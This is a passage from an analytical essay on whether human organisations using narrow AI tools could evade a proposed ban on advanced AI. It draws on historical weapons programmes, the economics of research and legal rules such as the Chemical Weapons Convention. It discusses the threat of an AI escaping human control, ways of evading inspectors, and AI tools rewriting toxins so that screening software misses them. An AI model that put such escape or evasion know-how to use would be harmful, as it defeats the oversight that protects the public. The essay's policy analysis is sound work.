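He argues partly on economic grounds that people want to be at their destination rather than to have good directions. As programs get faster, the person checking them causes a larger share of the delay. If that person accounts for half the time a share-trading program takes to act, improving the program can at most double the overall speed. A competitor can avoid this limit by letting its program trade without a person checking it.

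He also thinks programs that can act will be more intelligent, because they can decide which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always do what a tool does by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is a bad idea, and it doesn't account for the harm an agent might do while learning. AlphaFold shows that a program can become extremely good at one task without acting on the world. The economic argument seems stronger than this one.

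Gwern accepts that the law may slow or stop the change, but thinks the pressure will always be there. Suppose a ban requires people to check the results of the 1,000-day project, and a proper check takes 20 days. Before the institute had tools, the check was about 2 per cent of the work, so skipping it saved little time. Once tools have cut the rest to ten days, the check takes two-thirds of the time, and the project runs three times as fast if the staff sign without reading. Each improvement in the tools therefore makes it more tempting to have people approve results without checking them.

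Something similar has happened in American health insurance. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, using a program that flagged mismatched codes. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per request would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the system was a simple sorting tool that used no AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. If that description is right, even a very simple program can reduce an expert's role to signing off on its output.

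People have some reasons not to approve a tool's output unread. A specialist who is personally liable for a bad result will want to read the output first, and professional bodies may defend their members' authority. But an employer can set quotas that leave no time for reading, and a director with something to hide may prefer staff who don't check carefully.

### When people with tools become an AI system

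European data protection law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, so it already has to distinguish real human decisions from nominal ones. Under official guidelines, a company can't escape the rule by adding a token human, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even though they formally make the final choice.

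An inspector could apply the same idea to the institute by asking whether its output would change if a program that always approved replaced the staff. One way to test this is to plant mistakes, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether the screeners notice. If the institute's specialists catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they are contributing to the output, but if they catch none, they are not checking the results. Counting how often people overrule the tools isn't enough, because if a tool is right 99 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 990 results out of 1,000, only 10 fewer than a reviewer who reads nothing.

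The inspector would also have to ask who chooses each next step. A tool that predicts a shape when a biochemist asks for one is narrow. But if software splits the client's request into forty sub-tasks, sends each to a tool, reads the results and chooses the next step, it is setting goals within the project, and nobody can reasonably call the whole arrangement a narrow tool. The institute has then become an AI system with people working for it, rather than a group of people using tools, even if each of its programs is legal when tested separately.

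A director may still choose the target. That matters a great deal for the danger that a system will escape human control, but very little for deliberate misuse, where the danger comes from the director. The director also has to trade speed against human involvement. In the 1,000-day example, the institute's speed-up stays below fivefold if people keep doing the last fifth of the work themselves. To get close to a hundredfold, the institute has to hand that work to software too, and once the software also directs the project, the institute loses its best argument that the ban doesn't apply to it.

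## Have organisations without AI already built the means of catastrophe?

Real organisations have built weapons of mass destruction, or tried to, with much cruder tools than those of the imaginary institute of 5,000. Historians know enough about four such efforts to compare them: the American project that produced the first atomic bombs, a small government experiment in bomb design, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the attacks planned by a Japanese religious cult.

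### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American effort, with British help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) puts the peak workforce at 125,310, in the summer of 1944. Turnover was so high that he estimates about 485,000 people worked on the project up to August 1945. At Hanford, in Washington state, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month. Full-scale work began in late 1942, and by the summer of 1945 the project had produced three bombs. No country has built its first bombs faster, according to Wellerstein's encyclopedia article *The Manhattan Project*.

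Most Manhattan Project workers built and ran factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or nearly $22 billion in 1996 prices. About 84 per cent went to Hanford and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which produced the nuclear material. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4 per cent of the total, and employed at most a couple of thousand people.

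Managers of the Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of the workforce, according to the historian Alexandra Levy in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* Even so, the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). The project stayed secret from Germany, Japan and the American public, but the Soviet Union had several spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos.

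This ignorance did little harm to routine work. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who oversaw the plants, recalled a contest at Oak Ridge between physicists and young local women who had learned only to watch dials and adjust the controls. The women produced more, because the physicists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations.

Calculation, by contrast, seems to have been slower when workers didn't know its purpose. Richard Feynman, who supervised a group of young soldiers running punched-card machines at Los Alamos, said in a 1975 lecture that they solved three problems in nine months before anyone told them what the numbers were for, and nine in three months afterwards. They had also reorganised the work by then, so ignorance can't explain the whole ninefold difference, and the account relies on Feynman's memory. But it is consistent with Ought's experiments, in which people who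 saw only a small part of a problem made progress, but very slowly.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, secretly tested how easily another country could design its own. It called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), three physicists with recent doctorates took part. They could use the laboratory's computers but only unclassified literature, and they had to communicate with their supervisors in writing so that facial expressions couldn't give them hints.

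The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took three, although the physicists worked part-time and spent only about three person-years on it in total. An experienced weapons designer then told them that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The wartime scientists at Los Alamos included some of the best physicists in the world, but the three at Livermore knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to read. The skill required had fallen a long way in 20 years without AI, though not to the level of an ordinary graduate. James Frank, the designer who oversaw the final report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. He also thought that documents convey much less than people expect, because much weapons work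 depends on skills that people learn by practising alongside others.

Nobody built the bomb, and designing it was cheap compared with building it. An appendix to the physicists' report estimated that the facilities to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, or roughly $600 million today. Running them would take several hundred employees and $10 million a year. The institute of 5,000 has enough people for that, but it would need a large industrial site that a satellite could photograph.

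### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and at about the same time it began to expand its own programme hugely. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counts nearly 50 institutes and production facilities under civilian cover, plus five military ones. No reliable budget figures are public, but estimates put the workforce in the tens of thousands.

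Slides published by the University of Maryland (2013) describe how the managers hid the purpose behind cover stories they called "legends". The open legend, for local people, was that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work really was civilian. The closed legend was that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the aim was to make weapons. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

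The real number who knew was probably higher. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for. Former employees also have a reason to claim ignorance. Even so, very few people knew the whole plan. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions made at the top.

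Foreign governments had some warning. In 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government protested several times without result. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he said the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated.

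Britain and the United States protested privately about the programme in May 1990, and the Soviet Union denied everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered the draft denial to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew it was false. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme and ordered it stopped, and Alibek defected later that year. According to the University of Maryland slides, a state had successfully cheated on the treaty for 18 years in the absence of inspections.

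### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert the apocalypse and later that they should bring it about. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries.

Most of what outsiders know about the cult's biological weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Danzig is the former Navy Secretary who compared bureaucracies with AI. His team interviewed members of the cult in prison, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, a political scientist who worked on the early stages of the study, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

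The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a doctor. From 1990 to 1993 the cult released tonnes of material from trucks and a rooftop, but apparently nobody became ill, not even members who breathed it in by accident. The cult most likely never had an effective agent. Bleek thinks that even with one, it would have failed at several later steps. Its members were also easily distracted. Some visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia to look for uranium.

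Danzig blamed the failure partly on a lack of practical skill. He said at the study's launch that bacteria require "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Asahara instead decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The cult did make a chemical weapon, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. About twelve members of the inner circle carried out its attacks. Others helped staff the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for. Members of the inner circle could not easily leave, because they had already taken part in crimes and the cult had in 1989 killed a man who wanted to leave.

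The police had come close to discovering the weapons programme several times. In 1990 they arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities, which delayed its biological work until 1992. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

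### The four cases compared

| | Manhattan Project | Nth Country Experiment | Soviet programme after 1972 | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | About 485,000 in all | Three for the design; several hundred more to produce the material | Tens of thousands | An inner circle of about a dozen, with helpers from 10,000 members |
| Time | Three years | Three years, part-time | About two decades | Five years, with no working biological weapon |
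| Cost | $1.89 billion | $60 million for facilities that nobody built | No reliable figure | Millions of dollars |
| Tools available | Desk calculators and punched-card machines | Published research and 1960s computers | Conventional microbiology and early genetic engineering | Mostly home-made equipment |
| Share who knew the aim | A small minority | Everyone | Officially 30 of 4,200 at one institute, or 0.7 per cent | Perhaps 0.1 per cent |
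| How outsiders found out | Spies, then the bombing of Hiroshima | The laboratory briefed officials | Defectors | The police investigation after the subway attack |
| What stopped or slowed it | Producing the nuclear material | The design was all the laboratory wanted | Defections, foreign pressure and the Soviet collapse | Lack of skill, fear of a raid, then arrests |

These four cases are a biased sample, because a group that kept its secret completely would not be in the table. Historians can study the Soviet programme because people defected from it. The two projects that produced weapons on a large scale also had a state's money, police and power to keep foreigners out. Aum Shinrikyo had as many members as some armies have soldiers, but it had to hide from the Japanese government.

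None of these organisations had AI in the modern sense, and by the mid-1980s governments had built about 70,000 nuclear warheads without it. A ban on AI therefore cannot be justified as the only barrier to catastrophic weapons. It might still be justified if AI would remove the obstacles that held these organisations back. Those obstacles were the number of people required, the skill and materials they needed, and the risk that somebody would talk. It also matters whether the narrow tools that a ban would leave on sale would remove the same obstacles.

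### What do narrow tools change?

Narrow tools save little labour on a nuclear weapon. A laptop can now do in moments the calculations that took Feynman's group months. But if software had done all the work at Los Alamos for free, the Manhattan Project would still have cost 96 per cent as much. Amdahl's formula applies to budgets as well as to time, so software can save no more than the share of the budget spent on the work it replaces. Better simulation also doesn't supply the nuclear material, which the National Security Archive still considers the most significant barrier to the spread of these weapons.

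Biology is more worrying, since it needs no industrial plant on the scale of Oak Ridge and the best tools are improving quickly. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies concluded that AI tools could help to design simple harmful molecules, such as toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. Anyone with a design would still have to produce it in a laboratory. The conclusion about viruses soon began to look dated. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and the researchers started from a well-known natural one. Skilled people still had to make and test every design in the laboratory.

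Many of these tools are already public. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 AI tools for biology in 2025. They put 13 in the category of greatest concern for misuse, and eight of those were fully open for anyone to download. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, repeated these findings in February 2026. A ban based on general ability or very large training runs would probably not cover most of the 13.

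Tools can also weaken controls on materials. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that protein-design programs could rewrite known toxins so that some of the checking software missed them. After its developers updated it, the software still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

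These narrow tools would not have given Aum Shinrikyo the practical skill it lacked. Nobody can learn to keep a culture alive from a structure predictor, and the cult's failures began well before any step where a better design would have helped. The institute is in a much stronger position because it already employs biochemists with that skill. Narrow tools therefore add most to groups that are already capable, which makes them a greater concern with governments than with cults.

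### Fewer people to keep quiet

The risk that members will talk depends on how many of them know the aim. Suppose each insider has a chance of one in 1,000 of going to a newspaper or a foreign government in any year. If 30 people know, as officially at Vector, the chance that at least one of them does so within 18 years is

1 − 0.999^(30 × 18),

or about 42 per cent. If tools let three people do the work of those 30, it falls to about 5 per cent. The rate is invented, and real insiders influence each other, but the direction is clear. A tool that replaces nine scientists in ten also removes nine potential defectors in ten. This is the most important way in which narrow tools could make the Soviet method easier, and a regulator who measures only what a tool can design would miss it.

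Tools can also help a director watch the staff who remain. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in every Biopreparat institute to guard documents and control communications. Software could do some of that work with fewer people, as it could for the work of the East German secret police.

Outsiders also have better tools for finding secret projects. In 2021 researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Levy doubts that anyone could keep a project the size of the Manhattan Project secret for long today, because of the internet and social media. Inspectors probably have the advantage when a project needs large buildings, and plotters when it fits inside an ordinary laboratory, as some biological work does.

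### Did any of them threaten to outthink humanity?

Supporters of a ban can reply that this argument does not address their main concern. Scher and colleagues fear an AI that escapes human control and outwits everyone who tries to stop it. None of these four organisations could do that. The Manhattan Project answered to a president. The Soviet programme could design weapons but could not stop two of its senior officials from leaving. Aum Shinrikyo failed to deceive its neighbours, although the police were slow to listen to them.

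This reply seems right to me as far as capability goes, but the Soviet case complicates it on the question of control.

By November 1986 the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, was setting deadlines for destroying the stockpiles because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors. According to the University of Maryland slides, the defence ministry and Biopreparat kept getting the deadlines extended until 1990, and advanced research never stopped. After Yeltsin ordered the programme to end, he complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was happening. The slides leave open whether he was serious about ending it.

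No one has found a convincing account of what the weapons were for. Part of the original push came from biologists who wanted money for genetics and knew the military had it. The slides suggest that the programme may simply have "run amok" if the plans for using the weapons were as weak as they appear. That would make it a partial example of harm that nobody chose, caused by departments each protecting their own work.

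Grace's comparison of AI with corporations also looks less reassuring if we replace the corporations with governments. Many people think a nuclear war between states could kill a large part of humanity, and false alarms have brought such a war closer more than once.

Even so, the Soviet officials got their way by delaying, lying and controlling what their leaders heard. These are old bureaucratic methods, and they depend on having a state to hide in. Once Pasechnik talked, foreign governments knew where to look, and within three years the Russian president had admitted the programme. The kind of AI that Scher and colleagues fear could keep copies of itself in many places and would have no staff who might defect.

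## Could a collective improve itself, or build the AI that is banned?

A collective could try to imitate the feedback loop that people fear in AI, using better tools and methods to develop still better ones. Its staff could instead build the banned AI directly.

### Better tools for building better tools

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) proposed a programme of the first kind. He treated a person's ability as the product of a system made up of the trained person, their physical tools, the language they think in and the methods they follow. He doubted that people were limited by their intelligence, and he expected an improvement in any part of the system to lead to improvements in the others.

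His strategy was to take the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones. He wanted to begin with computer programmers, partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, but more importantly because his own researchers wrote programs, so any tool that helped programmers would speed up the research. In one of his fictional scenes, a computer reviews the record of how people reached a conclusion and picks out the steps that contributed most and least. The institute of 5,000 could use a tool like that to revise its rule book.

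In a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart's team as a test case. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps improving its tools in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. Engelbart came closer to this than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

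In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that the mouse made people more productive, but not much more productive at finding further improvements. Suppose a first improvement raises a team's output by a share *g*, and each improvement leads to another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is less than 1, the gains add up to roughly

*g* / (1 − *r*).

If *g* is 10 per cent and *r* is 0.5, the team ends up about 20 per cent more productive and then stops improving. If *r* is 1 or more, it keeps improving without limit. Yudkowsky later wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* about the returns from reinvesting intelligence in this way, and he worded it to include well-coordinated groups as well as single minds.

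Engelbart's loop also arguably did work, but for the whole computer industry. Engineers now design chips on computers that run on earlier chips, and nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. An industry-wide loop is less useful to a plotter than UberTool would be, because the improvements spread. Hanson lists information leaks among the things that stop one competitor from getting far ahead of the rest. If the institute invents a better way to organise research, employees who leave will take it with them, and the governments trying to stop the institute can use it too.

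### What a firm can change about itself

Some people think organisations already improve themselves in the way people fear AI could. A software company's developers can improve their bug-tracking system, which then helps them fix their other software and the tracking system itself. The company can also retrain its staff or hire people with new skills. Anyone who counts the people and the software as one mind could say that this mind often modifies itself.

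Arbital objects that a company can't improve most of the basic algorithms it runs on, because they are in its employees' brains. Companies that try to do something similar tend to add bureaucracy rather than improve those brains. Yudkowsky has made the same point about humanity in general, arguing that discoveries help people make more discoveries but that the human brain has hardly changed in ten thousand years.

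Programmers commonly forget to neutralise what users type into a web form, which can let an attacker type in commands and steal the database. A company can train 500 programmers to avoid this mistake, and some will still make it. A program that could edit itself would need to correct this tendency only once, and every copy would have the correction. Teaching a second person to understand a large program also takes about as long as teaching the first.

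The company does have a good answer to this example. It can buy a tool that neutralises the input automatically. A firm can rewrite any part of its work that it has moved into software. But it then depends more and more on the speed of the people who do the rest, and if it replaces them too, it has built an AI system.

Factories provide some of the best measurements of how organisations learn. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. A factory that makes 1,000 aircraft a year doubles its total by the end of its second year, then again by the end of its fourth and eighth. Each further 20 per cent cut therefore takes twice as long as the one before, so improvement slows down instead of accelerating into an explosion.

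### Why new ideas get more expensive

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research that makes it possible to be more exact about self-improvement. In a simple form, it is

new ideas per year = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*.

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of ideas they already have, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually taken to be between 0 and 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent *φ* is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, the stock of ideas grows at a rising percentage rate only if *φ* is greater than 1.

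Suppose *λ* is 0.5. Doubling the institute's staff raises its output of ideas by only 41 per cent. To get ten years of research in one year, the director needs 100 times as many people, or 500,000. They would spend 500,000 person-years on work that the original staff could do in ten years with 50,000 person-years. If *λ* is 0.75, the director still needs about 108,000 people. Economists have no precise estimate of *λ*, but if it is below 1, a group that hires more people to work faster will produce less per person. An AI that ran ten times as fast would avoid this loss, because it would do the same steps in the same order.

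Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues measured how the amount of research needed for progress has changed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They also found that the growth produced by a given research effort across the American economy halved about every 13 years.

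This result depends on counting every doubling as the same amount of progress. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. But percentage growth is the right measure for a self-improvement loop, because the loop has to keep multiplying what the group can do.

An 18-fold increase over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the last. Suppose the institute took over this work with a staff of fixed size, and the first doubling took two years. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if each one made the staff more productive, assuming output rises in proportion to effort.

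| Gain in the staff's productivity from each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 39 years |
| 14 per cent | 20 years |
| 20 per cent | 16 years |
| 129 per cent | 4 years |

Only the last row looks like the loop that people fear in AI, with each step taking half as long as the one before. The chip designers in the data were already using better computers every year, so the 14 per cent already reflects that help, and the institute would need gains beyond it. Chips are probably the best real example of tools that improve tools, and even there the industry had to keep adding people.

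### Doing the forbidden research by hand

If a collective's staff can build an AI that undergoes an intelligence explosion, the collective doesn't need to undergo one itself. Human researchers have made nearly all the progress in AI so far. They would still have their skills after a ban, and many would be unemployed.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. AI has improved through both more computation and better algorithms, so if only one were limited, AI could still improve through the other. The treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored buildings, and better AI chips. An international office would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled. Governments could allow controlled activities but would have to monitor them. Countries would also have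 to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

The treaty exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and climate models, if it doesn't advance general abilities. The institute's work on enzymes is clearly exempt. Its work on a better structure predictor is harder to classify, because a method that trains one kind of model with less computing power may work on others. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, but the transformer soon became the basis of nearly all large language models. Scher and colleagues expect that exempt research will sometimes advance general abilities by accident, and they want a secure system for reporting and containing such advances. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, since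 a new method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues think the ban on research is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They counted 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six AI models and, allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, estimated that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. The number critical to the most advanced work is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

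If the institute replaced its entire staff with AI researchers, it would employ about as many as all the leading companies combined, and inspectors would almost certainly notice. But the institute could hide a few hundred among its biochemists, and that might be enough. The treaty's inspectors would interview people who used to work on restricted topics and track where they work now. Governments could also pay these people to do other work. An international centre founded in 1994 did this for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not have to sell their skills elsewhere.

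The staff might also get help from today's general-purpose chatbots, which the treaty leaves legal. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that inspectors would find it much harder to tell how an existing model is being used than to notice someone training a new one. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a ban adopted now would leave researchers with stronger chatbots than the treaty's drafters had in mind.

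### How quickly would the computing limits stop working?

At the threefold yearly fall in computation that Scher and colleagues cite, training that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the treaty's upper limit, would drop below the monitoring line of 10²² after

log(100) / log(3) = 4.2 years.

The treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings would weaken in the same way. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to perform 10²². To keep pace, officials would have to cut the limit to about five chips after one year and to one chip after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues say that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

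Training a model with less compute than the monitoring line would not by itself give anyone an ASI. Companies have already trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none of those models has taken over the world. If training an ASI would require 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, which is only a guess, the same trend would take ten and a half years to bring that requirement below 10²² FLOP.

The threefold rate comes from years when large laboratories ran large experiments and published many of their methods, so it would probably fall a long way under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives another reason to expect slower progress. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper's tests on small models and survey of other research accounted for less than a hundredfold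 gain. Much of the rest came from methods, above all the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the model. A group that had to keep its models small to avoid inspectors would therefore get less from the known methods, and might not notice that a new one works.

The number of researchers matters too. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people. That would leave 70 of the 70,000 people who attend conferences. The table uses Jones's exponent to estimate how long the hundredfold fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would then take if only the number of researchers changed.

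| People still doing the research | Time if *λ* = 0.5 | Time if *λ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000, as now | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 5,000 in a secret institute | 16 years | 30 years |
| 70 in an underground network | About 130 years | About 750 years |

The penalty for working in parallel now helps people evading the ban, because the few researchers who remain rarely duplicate one another's work. With *λ* at 0.5, removing 99.9 per cent of researchers removes only about 97 per cent of the progress. The ban still delays hobbyists by a long time, but it delays a government that hides thousands of researchers much less. The last row is also the least reliable, since 70 brilliant people might quickly find something as important as the transformer. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on an entirely different approach to AI and would be hard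 to detect.

### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". American courts have never fully settled whether the government may restrict it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violates freedom of speech.

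Past controls have also failed to contain ideas that many people wanted. The United States treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, but by then Phil Zimmermann's program PGP, released in 1991, had spread around the world. Nuclear secrecy has worked better, helped by the fact that nobody can build a bomb without nuclear material. If algorithms keep improving, AI researchers will need less and less of anything that inspectors can count.

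Tracking researchers and interviewing them about their ideas would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it may give one to ten people control of a superintelligence. That is a good argument for people who expect superintelligence soon, but it is much weaker for anyone who thinks it is a century away, since they would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power they don't expect to see.

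A ban might also stop research that would make AI safer. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published a method of training AI from human judgements about its behaviour. They saw it as safety work, but it became one of the main steps in turning language models into useful chatbots. An official reading the paper then would have had good reasons both to fund the work and to forbid it. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers know how to make ASI safe, so a rule that blocked such work could prolong it.

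Inspections also depend on researchers knowing what they are working on. The institute's director could give one team a problem about memory use in protein models, ask another to speed up a forecasting program, and have a handful of people combine the results into a better way to train general AI. Ought's experiments suggest that this would be slow and that the handful would have to do most of the hard thinking, but the rest of the staff could pass an interview honestly because they wouldn't know there was anything to report.

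## Could a ban cover such collectives, and at what price?

If the institute's director splits forbidden research into individually legal jobs, inspectors who check each job separately will find nothing wrong. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with poisons, cash, exports and prices.

A rule by component applies to each system or part separately, as the draft treaty's training limits do. A rule by purpose forbids holding or combining otherwise lawful things for a forbidden purpose. A rule by effect forbids reaching a stated capability or outcome by any means. Most existing laws against combinations are rules by purpose, so enforcing them depends heavily on how purpose is proved.

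### Chlorine and the parts of a weapon

Chlorine was the first poison gas to kill soldiers on a large scale, in 1915, but it also makes water safe to drink. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore can't sensibly ban it outright. The treaty instead uses a rule called the general purpose criterion. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the organisation that enforces the treaty, explains that any toxic chemical or ingredient for one counts as a weapon unless someone makes or keeps it for a permitted purpose. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* lists the only four permitted purposes: peaceful work such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't rely on poisoning people, and law enforcement.

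The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit its stated purpose, which gives inspectors some evidence of intent. For example, tonnes of chlorine would be normal at a waterworks but suspicious at a language school. The treaty treats each component of a weapon as a weapon, even if its owner stores the components separately. A similar rule for the institute would cover a dangerous design in one building and the equipment to produce it in another.

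Inspectors can't observe intent, so they mostly count components. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, facilities for chemicals on three lists are open to inspection, as are some factories that make unlisted chemicals.

The treaty has worked well with governments that cooperate. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed that members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it then dropped chlorine on its own towns, according to the OPCW's investigators. The OPCW's members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights in 2021, several years after the attacks.

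A purpose rule can also cover too much. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car, letterbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the treaty, because revenge is not a permitted purpose. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, since it didn't believe Congress had meant to treat a local assault as chemical warfare.

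### Many small deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone could avoid the report by depositing $9,900 on each of several days, and each deposit would be lawful on its own. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report.

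To prove the offence, the government must show that someone split the transactions, knew that banks report large ones, and meant to avoid a report. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno and paid part of the debt with cheques that he bought for less than $10,000 each from different banks. The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting the transactions was illegal. In response, Congress soon ended that requirement by removing the word "willfully", on which the decision rested.

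The splitting offence doesn't require the money to come from crime, and investigators have often seized legal money under it. An audit by the Treasury's inspector for tax matters (TIGTA), *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), examined a random sample of seizures by tax investigators. The auditors could identify the source of the money in 278 cases, and in 252 of them it was legal. Investigators justified seizures mainly by the pattern of transactions, and usually interviewed the owners only afterwards, to establish what they had known and intended. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 cases, but in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had considered them.

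Small deposits can have a simple explanation. The Dehko family, who ran a supermarket in Michigan, said they kept their deposits small because their insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash. The government seized about $35,000 from them in 2013 and later returned it.

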